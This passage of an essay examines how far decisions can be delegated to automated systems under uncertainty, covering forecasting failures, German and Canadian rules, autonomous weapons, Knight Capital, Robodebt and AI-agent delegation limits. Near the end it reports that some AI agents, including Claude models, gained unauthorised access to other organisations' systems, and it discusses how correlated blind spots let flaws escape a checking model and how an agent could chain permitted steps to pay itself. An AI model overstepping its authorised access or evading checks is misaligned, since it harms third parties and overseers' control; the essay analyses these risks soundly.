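The line through ten counts is the best method while the trend lasts, but once the trend reverses, it is much worse than repeating the latest count. Its error grows further the following week, because eight of the nine changes between its ten counts are still increases.

Flu Trends probably suffered from both problems. Its engineers chose a few dozen search terms from 50 million, so some may have matched the flu season by coincidence. Conditions then changed when swine flu arrived out of season and news reports led healthy people to search for flu. Katsikopoulos and colleagues couldn't determine how much each problem contributed, because Google kept the model secret.

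The stable-world principle is harder to use before a system fails than after. In 2008 Google's engineers had several years of data in which flu came every winter, and they could reasonably have called that stable. To apply the principle, a manager needs some reason to expect the future to resemble the past, and past data alone can't provide one. She may know, for instance, that the laws of physics govern a process or that a contract fixes the rules for five years.

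### Simple rules are also automatic

The recency rule is itself an algorithm, which a program could apply in one line of code without human judgement. The Flu Trends comparison is therefore evidence against complex models in unstable conditions. It provides little evidence about whether a person should decide, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues didn't test human forecasters.

Gigerenzer's other evidence is mostly of the same kind. Managers at an airline assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. A study found that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model. For a clothing firm using the same nine-month rule, the figures were 17% and 25%, and for an online CD shop the two methods tied. The managers based the rule on experience, but once they had stated it, a computer could apply it to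 every customer.

A rule drawn from experience can also stop working. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise a checklist by the historian Allan Lichtman, which pointed to Donald Trump's victory in 2016 when polls favoured Hillary Clinton. Lichtman used it again in 2024 to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. Some items on the list, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, also require a person's judgement.

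Complex methods have also improved since the early comparisons. The statistician Spyros Makridakis has run forecasting contests for decades, and simple methods did surprisingly well in the first of them. In his 2020 contest, which used Walmart's sales records, the most accurate entries relied on machine learning. This fits Gigerenzer's principle, since Walmart had years of data on thousands of products, but it shows that businesses often face conditions stable enough for complex methods to be worth using.

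Gigerenzer's principle supports a rule about automation only if people notice and respond to change better than the available programs do. Gigerenzer believes they do, writing that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. This is plausible for swine flu, since a doctor reading the newspaper in April 2009 would have known that something unusual was happening. But she could have used that knowledge to switch from Flu Trends to the recency rule, without forecasting anything herself.

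### Radical uncertainty and extreme payoffs

In their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend the argument from changing data to situations where nobody can list what might happen. According to Project Syndicate's *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty*, they challenge a central premise of mainstream economics, that people can know the consequences of their decisions in advance and express them as risks.

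Kay and King ask what probability someone could have given to the invention of the wheel before anyone had thought of it. This is an example of unawareness, because the person would have had to describe a wheel to give a probability, and describing it would have meant inventing it.

Kay and King also discuss President Obama's 2011 decision to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from well under half to 95%. Obama concluded that the numbers obscured the uncertainty, and treated the odds as roughly even. Kay and King think that in such cases people should first ask what is going on, then look for a course of action that would work if any of several answers were true. Bin Laden was there, but one success isn't enough to judge whether Obama reasoned well.

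In his 2008 essay *The Fourth Quadrant*, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, distinguished bets that depend only on whether something happens from those that also depend on how big it is. He thought statistical models could be useful for the first kind even where extremes are common, but considered them dangerous for the second kind when distributions are fat-tailed, as in Weitzman's climate forecasts.

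In a riverside town where floods halve in frequency each time the damage doubles, an analyst can estimate the chance of a flood more reliably than the expected damage. If she lists five sizes of flood, the chance of a flood in a given year is about 1.94% and the expected damage is £400,000. If she lists ten, the chance rises only to just under 2%, but the expected damage doubles to £800,000. An insurer that pays each household a flat £500 after any flood can use her model, but an insurer that promises to repair all the damage can't, because its costs depend on floods that nobody there has seen.

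*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) cites the American mortgage crisis of 2007 as an example of what such models can do. Lenders had assumed that large numbers of borrowers would not default together. As an invented example, suppose each of 100 loans has a 5% chance of defaulting in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 that year is about one in fifty million. Now suppose that one year in twenty brings a slump in which 30% of borrowers default, while in other years fewer than 4% do. The average is still 5%, but the chance of more than 20 defaults is now about one in twenty.

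An investor who believes the first figure may also borrow heavily to buy such loans because they look almost free of risk, which makes the eventual loss larger. Lehman and colleagues argue that optimising against a model's known risks can in this way increase the danger from risks it omits. A program can do the same faster, because it searches for the options its model scores highest, including those that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

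### Does every choice imply a probability?

Milton Friedman's claim that people's choices reveal probabilities is part of subjectivism, a wider view that the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so they see all uncertainty as a kind of risk.

The best argument for this view concerns betting. Suppose a woman will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for £1.10, and she will get back £1 whatever the weather. She can rule out such guaranteed losses only if her prices follow the laws of probability, which here means adding up to £1. An organisation that pays far more to prevent one death than another, for no reason it can give, wastes money in a similar way.

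In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described choices that don't fit any set of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Known chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
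| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they had a probability in mind for black, preferring A would mean that it was below 1/3. But C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D would mean that they thought black more likely than red, which puts its probability above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both choices. In each case, people prefer the bet whose chances are known.

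Subjectivists usually answer that such people are making a mistake. The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a bettor can remove the uncertainty by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. His chance of winning is then exactly 1/3, however many balls of each colour the urn holds, so the bet is no worse than betting on red, whose share is known. The coin doesn't help if someone else, who may know what is in the urn, has already chosen the colour.

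Ellsberg reported that several distinguished economists kept to their choices after thinking them over. One defense of these choices is that a cautious person considers the whole range of probabilities and picks the bet with the highest minimum expected payoff. This applies the maximin rule to probabilities instead of outcomes. The lowest expected payoffs are about $33 for A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so she should choose A over B and D over C, as most people do.

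A program could use one probability for black, as a subjectivist would, or a range, as Ellsberg would. The dispute matters for automation because it affects what a system should report. If a program reports only 1/3, its user can't tell whether that number comes from counting the red balls or from not knowing how many are black. A bank might reasonably act at once in the first case and have a person investigate in the second.

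Knightians, who hold that some uncertainty can't be measured, say that invented numbers are poor guides even if they are consistent. The woman with the rain tickets could avoid every guaranteed loss by pricing them at 99p and 1p, and still lose heavily in a dry summer. Only evidence can prevent that kind of error. A consistent probability is also useless if it answers the wrong question, and *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about forecasts of the distant future, says that knowing which questions to ask is often the hardest part.

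The subjectivist can fairly reply that someone still has to decide, and that a person who refuses to state a number will act on an unstated one that nobody can check. Each side seems right about a different case. A bank with a rough but honest estimate of fraud on a new payment app should use it and correct it as records come in. But if one wrong answer could ruin the bank before any records arrive, the bank would be unwise to let a program act on that estimate alone.

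### Can a machine compute the future?

Business researchers have recently debated how far AI can overcome Knightian uncertainty. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, say this uncertainty presents entrepreneurs with four connected problems: people lack relevant knowledge (actor ignorance), events are not settled beforehand (practical indeterminism), other people create new things (agentic novelty), and competitors react to one another's plans (competitive recursion).

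The last of these can make a good forecast wrong once several companies act on it. Suppose a program finds a street corner where 500 people a day would stop for coffee, and a café needs 200 to break even. If five chains use similar programs and all open there, each gets 100 customers a day and loses money. A better program might account for the other four chains, but they could have better programs too.

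Townsend and colleagues argue that some of these problems are computationally irreducible, which limits what AI can do for entrepreneurs. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it ends is to go through every step. That would limit human forecasts as well as machine forecasts, since an entrepreneur can't calculate in a moment what a supercomputer would need to simulate in full. The argument may show that nobody can predict whether a new business will succeed, without showing that a person should be the one to guess.

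Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, started from the opposite position, that AI is a reason to revise the concept. Knight's own test allows for this, because whether a case belongs to a group of similar ones depends on who is grouping them. A manufacturer who has seen three factory extensions may find his own case unique. A program with records of 50,000 might find several hundred close matches, although it can't find any for a product unlike anything before it.

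AI may also help under uncertainty without making the decision. Weiser and von Krogh suggest in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty* that it can scan for developments people have missed, propose unusual options and model scenarios for them to consider. This could reduce unawareness that comes from a person's limited reading or imagination. For example, a bank that had never heard of telephone swindles might learn of them from a system that reads fraud reports from other countries.

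Lehman and colleagues make a more technical argument about how engineers train AI systems, focusing on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The standard mathematics assumes that the program will run in the same world it trained in. Engineers know this is false, so they add more situations to the training. Lehman and colleagues call this "anticipate-and-train", and object that engineers can add only situations they have thought of.

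They compare this with evolution, which works without foresight. Living things vary, and unexpected events eliminate the variants that are poorly suited to the new conditions. Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and spread rapidly, though they had not evolved to live there. The example is encouraging but selective, since most species that arrive somewhere new die out unnoticed. A bank could hardly choose a fraud-detection system this way, because the bad systems would harm customers before they were eliminated.

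Their mushroom example is closer to everyday decisions. A neural network trained to recognise edible mushrooms will return a probability for a species missing from its training data, and may give a high one because the cap and stem resemble those of safe kinds. A sensible person leaves an unknown mushroom alone without needing a better estimate, because she knows that the estimate is unreliable and that a mistake could kill her. For the same reason, an airliner carries more fuel than the flight should need.

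### Do the arguments apply to present models?

Google Flu Trends could do one thing and learned about the world only when engineers updated it. General-purpose models, which answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language, are less limited, and this weakens the argument from Google Flu Trends. A model that can search the web could have read about swine flu the day the news broke. It could also look up the CDC's latest figure and apply the recency rule, if that seemed the best method.

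Lehman and colleagues accept that these models succeed in many situations their mathematics seems to leave out. They attribute this to the enormous range of training text, which leaves few requests entirely new. As evidence of a remaining weakness, they cite the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and note that these had resisted language models "until recently". When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that a newer model had reached 62.7% on its standard set-up by September.

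It is therefore hard to argue that current models can't handle tasks unlike those in their training. But each of these games has fixed rules and a definite goal, and a bad move harms nobody. Learning an unfamiliar game shows that a system can cope with a new small world. It is weaker evidence that the system can cope with a large world, where other people may change the rules and some consequences are ones nobody has anticipated.

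People who learned to drive in America can drive in Britain without further training, though with some discomfort. Lehman and colleagues thought it extremely ambitious to ask the same of a system trained only on American roads. In 2025 the British company Wayve said that its system, developed mainly on British roads, had adapted to American ones after several hundred hours of local driving. By the company's own account, the system still needed local practice, though far less than if it had started from scratch.

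Two of their other concerns apply however clever a model is. One is that millions of people may use copies of the same model, so a single weakness causes failures everywhere at once, like the fault that might cost a bank £30 million. The other is that small errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents that check their own work do better, but they have to recognise their mistakes.

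The arguments about radical uncertainty thus apply to present models mainly where they also apply to people. Neither a model nor a person could have given a sound probability for the wheel. A bank choosing between a model and a clerk needs to know which makes less costly mistakes in unfamiliar cases, and it can't learn that from the claim that the future is unknowable.

### A German statute and a proposed ban on weapons

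A law that limits automation needs a test that officials and courts can apply. In Germany, the test is how tightly the law defines the decision. Under Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion if the law lets her choose between several lawful results, as when she decides whether to order the removal of an illegally built shed. She has a margin of assessment if the law lets her judge whether a standard is met, as when an examiner marks an essay.

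Tax assessments are the usual example of decisions suitable for full automation, since the law sets the rates and allowances. The German tax code lets offices issue them by machine unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case.

The rule is reasonable because an official whom the law already binds to exact criteria can add little to what a program does except catch its errors. But section 35a covers only half of the stable-world principle, because it requires decisions to be well defined but doesn't require conditions to be stable. Extending a resident's parking permit might formally involve discretion and still have the same result every time. A subsidy that follows an exact formula could have unexpected effects on farming. The section also restricts only full automation, so an office can comply by having an official approve each of a program's proposals, even if she hardly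 reads them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes a test based on predictability. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target, so its user can't determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

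In earlier recommendations, the ICRC (2022) said that states should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. It counts a weapon as unpredictable if people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit what the rest can target, how long and over what area they can operate, and whether they can be used where civilians are present.

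These restrictions would limit the situations the weapon could encounter. A ship's defence system that fires only at fast incoming missiles, far out at sea and for a few minutes, encounters few situations its designers didn't expect, but in a city it might encounter many. A predictable mechanism isn't enough for the ICRC's purposes. A landmine predictably explodes when someone steps on it, but the person who lays it doesn't know whether that will be a soldier or a child.

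Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. A group of government experts drew up "elements for an instrument" before the members' November 2026 conference in Geneva. Human Rights Watch described these elements in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) as a possible basis for negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting such negotiations.

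They didn't succeed. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language and said that armed drones able to strike targets on their own were already in use in some conflicts.

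## The fourth view: delegate what can be undone or checked

Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate reduce the damage it can do, even if nobody can predict whom it will hit. The fourth view applies this idea to any decision whose outcome people can't forecast, and holds that they should limit the damage a mistake can do instead of trying to predict it. A machine may then act on its own if somebody can easily reverse what it does, or can check its work before anyone relies on it.

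Some managers delegate to people on this principle. In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos wrote that a few decisions are like one-way doors and need slow, careful thought. He wrote that most are like two-way doors, and that small teams should make them quickly because they can reverse them.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this idea mathematically in 1974. They considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and people may later learn more about the land's value. In that case, it is a mistake to compare only the costs and benefits expected today, because leaving the land alone also keeps a choice open. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

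Suppose a farmer is thinking of draining a marsh, with invented figures. There is a 60% chance that the new land will earn him £100,000. There is a 40% chance that the marsh has been protecting his other fields from floods, in which case he will lose £120,000. In thousands of pounds, draining it now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore favours draining. But a flood study due next year will show whether draining is safe. If the farmer waits for it, he loses £5,000 in crops either way, but he will drain the marsh only if it is safe to do so. Waiting is worth 0.6 × £100,000 − £5,000 = £55,000, which is £43,000 more than draining now.

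Now suppose that he can drain the marsh today and, if the study shows that this was a mistake, block the drains for £10,000 before the first flood. Draining today is then worth 0.6 × £100,000 − 0.4 × £10,000, or £56,000. This is slightly better than waiting, because he would always have to pay for waiting but has to pay to block the drains only if draining was a mistake.

The same sums work for any chance *p* that draining is harmful.

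| What the farmer does | Value (£ thousands) | Value if *p* is 40% | Worth doing if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains for good | 100 − 220*p* | 12 | 45% |
| Waits for the study | 95 − 100*p* | 55 | 95% |
| Drains now, undoes it if necessary | 100 − 110*p* | 56 | 91% |

If he can't go back, he needs to know whether the chance of harm is above or below 45%, which may be hard to tell. If he can block the drains, he only needs to be confident that the chance of harm is below 91%, so a much rougher forecast is enough when he can reverse the decision.

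It can do so only if he notices the mistake in time. Suppose he has a 90% chance of hearing the bad news before the flood. Draining now is worth about 52, less than waiting. If the chance is 50%, it is worth 34, and if he never hears, it is worth 12, the same as if he could not undo it. He would need to catch about 98% of such mistakes for acting first to beat waiting. Waiting has a similar weakness, because if the study is inconclusive, he has lost £5,000 and faces the same choice as before.

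### Checking the work first

Checking a machine's work is like waiting for the study, because both take a little time or money in every case to learn the truth before acting. Suppose a program prepares a bank's payments and gets 1% of them wrong, and a clerk can check each one for £4. Checking then costs an average of £400 per error, so if the bank were sure to notice every error after the payment had gone, checking would save money only if correcting an error afterwards cost more than that.

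Some work is much easier to check than to do. A computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof that took somebody years to find, and a programmer can test code without knowing how its author arrived at it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which AI systems looked for security flaws in software without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted, and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those they found. A wrong repair does little harm if a test rejects it before anybody installs it.

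The check has to fail in different places from the work, however. Suppose one AI model writes code with a flaw in 10% of tasks, and a second model misses 10% of flaws. If the failures are unrelated, flawed code gets past both in 1% of tasks, or 10 in every 1,000. But suppose that one task in five is hard for both models. On hard tasks the first makes a flaw 46% of the time and the second would miss it 46% of the time, while on the rest both rates are 1%. Each model's average is still 10%, yet about 42 flaws now escape in every 1,000 tasks. In Ghanem's notation, with *b* for the builder's error rate on a task and *t* for the tester's miss rate,

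chance of escape = average *b* × average *t* + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the two tend to fail on the same tasks.

Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, even if they come from different companies. Researchers have found related patterns among models that judge other models' answers, but he calls the full claim, which covers building, defending and testing software, a hypothesis. People share blind spots too. In an older experiment, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ghanem therefore doesn't insist on a human checker. A different kind of tool, such as a program that proves certain errors impossible, can provide an independent check for the errors it covers. In his view, only people should decide what the software ought to do, be accountable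 for it and have the power to halt it.

### One fault, many cases

The farmer drains one marsh, but a program applies the same rule to every case it receives, so the damage from a fault is proportional to the number of cases the program handles before someone stops it. If a bank's system wrongly blocks 1,000 payments an hour, at £10 each, and nobody notices over a 48-hour weekend, the bank loses £480,000. Reducing the cost of each error would help. An automatic halt after 500 blocked payments would also help, because it would limit the loss to £5,000 even if nobody had foreseen the fault.

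Knight Capital, an American stockbroker unconnected with the economist, had no such halt on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled this function to stop, and they never retested the function.

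In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over four million trades. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

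The loss averaged only about $115 per trade. Dhar considered high-frequency trading safe to automate because each error costs little, and each of these trades would have met that test. The total loss was large because the error was repeated. Reversing a trade also may not recover the money lost. The firm could sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, but only at the prices others would offer, and its own orders had helped to move those prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks.

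The firm's systems also sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Simply comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it could have revealed the fault, without any forecast of the market. The firm later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) announced.

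Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, repeated a different kind of error. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If that figure was higher than the person had reported, and they couldn't show it was wrong, the government demanded money back.

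A woman might be out of work for half the year, claim benefits and truthfully report no income, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight in a job for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Anyone with her records could have predicted exactly what the program would calculate. But an average doesn't show what she earned in a particular fortnight, so the government had no legal basis for a debt based on the average alone.

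Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. People complained from the start, and in 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government kept using the method until late 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It eventually agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.7 billion of debts claimed from more than 400,000 people. Families told a later royal commission that the demands had contributed to suicides.

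The program's arithmetic was right, so testing it would not have exposed the fault. Somebody had to check the rule against the law. People did notice the fault, but that was not enough. In the farmer's case, the person who hears the bad news can also block the drains and has every reason to, whereas a department that expects to recover billions may have reasons not to correct the fault.

### Setting limits for AI agents

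Users of AI agents often can't foresee which steps an agent will take, so developers have begun to sort tasks by what could go wrong and how easily someone could fix it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven characteristics to consider before delegating a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background, some of it sensitive, the task requires) and subjectivity (how much success depends on taste).

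Their definition of uncertainty covers ambiguity about the surroundings, the inputs and the chance of success, and they don't treat it as a reason to refuse delegation. They suggest that an organisation can rely on fixed checks at fixed points in stable conditions, but that people should step in as problems arise when conditions are uncertain. Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to confirm a result. If a result is easy to verify, as a mathematical proof is, the user doesn't need to trust the agent. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it requires either a trustworthy agent or a lot of expensive supervision.

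Reversibility is how far someone can undo a task's effects. Drafting an e-mail or marking a database entry is reversible, but sending the e-mail or deleting the database isn't. For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want clearer barriers to liability and "steeper authority gradients", presumably meaning tighter control from above. That advice needs care because they also report that steep gradients have caused errors in aviation and medicine, where junior staff hesitated to question their seniors. The framework is a proposal, and it includes no method for weighing its eleven characteristics when they conflict.

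Verifiability and reversibility alone already separate many tasks.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Correcting code that has thorough tests | Drafting a summary of medical research |
| **Hard to undo** | Paying an invoice that should match an order | E-mailing legal advice to a client |

An agent can probably correct the code alone. It can also pay the invoice if another program first compares the invoice with the order. The research summary is less safe than it looks, because an expert may need all day to find a wrong sentence that takes a second to delete. Neither safeguard is available for the legal advice, so the agent might write the e-mail and let a lawyer decide whether to send it.

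*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the actions that an agent may take without asking. Its example is an agent that rebooks business trips. The agent may reserve a seat and draft a message to the traveller if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask about anything near that limit, and it may not buy an international ticket without approval. The more serious an action is, the more confident the agent must be that the action is permitted. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that agents follow such limits reliably.

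Existing products work in a similar way. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a user of Anthropic's apps can let the company's AI model, Claude, read her calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. People sometimes stop reading repeated requests, so for long tasks Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can instead show the user a whole plan to approve.

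Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a partial measure of how much of agents' work falls within safe limits. It reports on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as e-mailing a customer.

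These figures are estimates based on Claude's classifications, because the researchers couldn't read the data for privacy reasons. When they compared its judgments with data they could inspect, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true share with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%. Claude could also miss a later review by a person, and it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test. Anthropic sells the agents it was studying.

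Another limit is that the researchers could examine these calls only one at a time. Irreversible calls could be a small share of all calls and still occur in a large share of tasks. If they were spread evenly, a task with 200 calls would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true figure may be much lower. Human involvement was also less common on more complex work, appearing in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

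A separate analysis of 500,000 Claude Code sessions found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can recognize some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Users seemed to move from checking beforehand to correcting afterwards. Newer users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that the important thing is whether someone can intervene. That seems right for code on a programmer's own computer, but it is less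 convincing for an e-mail or a payment, because interrupting after it has been sent doesn't help.

Limits on an agent should restrict what it can reach and do, whatever its users expect it to do, because some agents went beyond their authorised scope in 2026. In four incidents listed by Anthropic, for example, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Canada's impact levels

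Canada's federal government made reversibility part of a binding policy in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or help make official decisions about individuals and businesses. Departments must place each system at one of four levels before using it. The descriptions below come from the text in force before amendments in June 2025.

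| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The test in Germany's section 35a depends on how tightly the law defines a decision, whereas the Canadian levels depend on how the decision affects people. A strict formula for ending somebody's disability pension might pass the German test if a law permits it, but it would probably rank high in Canada. A discretionary choice about which of two similar letters to send might fail the German test but rank low in Canada.

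The Government of Canada amended the directive after its fourth review, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept reversibility and duration in all four levels and added the risks of the setting and the data. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. These records matter for the fourth view because a department has to know about an error before it can undo it.

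Departments find a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, whose current version the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system's percentage of the maximum determines its level. Duration and reversibility are now two factors among many. The section on a decision's impact is worth 52 points, or 31% of the total, and Level II runs from 26% to 50%. A system could therefore have the worst possible score for impact and still be placed at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. Real systems will usually score some points for their data and design, but because the scores are added together, low-risk data can partly offset the points for an irreversible decision.

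The instructions also require officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A system can therefore be rated less risky because nobody knows whether an effect is reversible. The farmer's sum leads to the opposite conclusion, since he waited because he didn't yet know. Regular reviews may correct such answers later, but that could be too late for an irreversible decision.

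### When undoing fails

Correcting a decision doesn't always undo the harm it caused. A welfare office can restore a wrongly stopped payment in a minute, but it can't give back the flat the claimant lost in the meantime. For many people in the Robodebt scheme, the harm was the years of fear before the refund. An official filling in a questionnaire in 2015 might still have honestly called the debts reversible, because the money could be refunded.

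Organisations also often rely on the person harmed to start the correction. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 applications, and everyone who appeals wins, but only 100 people appeal. Every decision could have been reversed, but 900 wrong refusals still stand. The people who don't appeal may be those who find forms hardest or are most ill. A fair estimate of reversibility has to include the share of errors that somebody will correct and how long that takes.

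A series of reversible steps can also produce an irreversible result. Suppose a shop's ordering program cuts purchases from a local supplier by 5% a month. The shop could reverse any one of these cuts the next month. But after two years it is buying only 29% of what it used to, and the supplier has closed. A program that assessed each order separately would not have flagged a problem. Delegation can also become hard to reverse inside the organisation, if the staff who once made the decisions have left and nobody remembers how to take over from the machine.

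Armesto and Kolb also point out that a company may allow the same employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but forbid her to do both for one payment. An agent that checks each step against its permissions would find each one allowed and could pay itself. So a company needs to limit sequences and totals as well as single actions. For example, it could cap how much an agent may spend in a day or how many records it may change before someone checks. To choose those limits, the company needs some idea of which combinations are dangerous, so it still has to foresee harm, though to a lesser degree.

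### When delay is expensive

Waiting was a good choice for the farmer because it cost only £5,000. If a year's delay cost him more than £48,000, he would do better to drain the marsh permanently today, even with a 40% chance of disaster. For some decisions, waiting even a few seconds is worse than risking a mistake. An attacker who has broken into a company's network may copy its files before anyone on the night shift has read the alert. When an aircraft is on a collision course, there is no time for a committee to deliberate. Ghanem includes time-criticality among his five criteria for granting a machine autonomy, alongside consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attack.

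Not acting can also be irreversible. A hospital that waits for better evidence about a drug can approve it next year, but some of this year's patients will have died by then. In the farmer's sum, leaving the marsh alone kept both options open. But when both choices have effects that can't be undone, a rule that favours the reversible option doesn't settle the matter, and somebody has to compare the possible losses and how likely they are.

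Sometimes a machine can act quickly to hold a situation until a person can decide. Armesto and Kolb suggest that a security agent might disconnect a suspicious computer from the network but not delete anything on it. A bank can likewise hold a doubtful payment for an hour instead of refusing it. Each hold still causes some disruption, and disconnecting a computer in an operating theatre could do more harm than the attack. But an organisation may be able to estimate the harm from an hour's interruption reasonably well even when it has no idea who the attacker is or what he wants.

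## How far outcomes can be predicted, and who errs less when they cannot

Advocates of the four views would give a parole board different advice about the same formula, and much of their disagreement is about two questions of fact. The first is why predictions are poor. If the method is at fault, the board might do well to wait, because better data and programs may eventually move parole across Dhar's frontier, but waiting will achieve nothing if people's lives are simply hard to foresee. The second is whether people make fewer mistakes than systems in unfamiliar cases. Dhar and Gigerenzer think so, whereas Meehl thought people usually overrate their ability to spot an exception. Someone who delegates only what she can undo or check needs the answers less, but somebody still has to make the remaining decisions.

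### The Fragile Families Challenge

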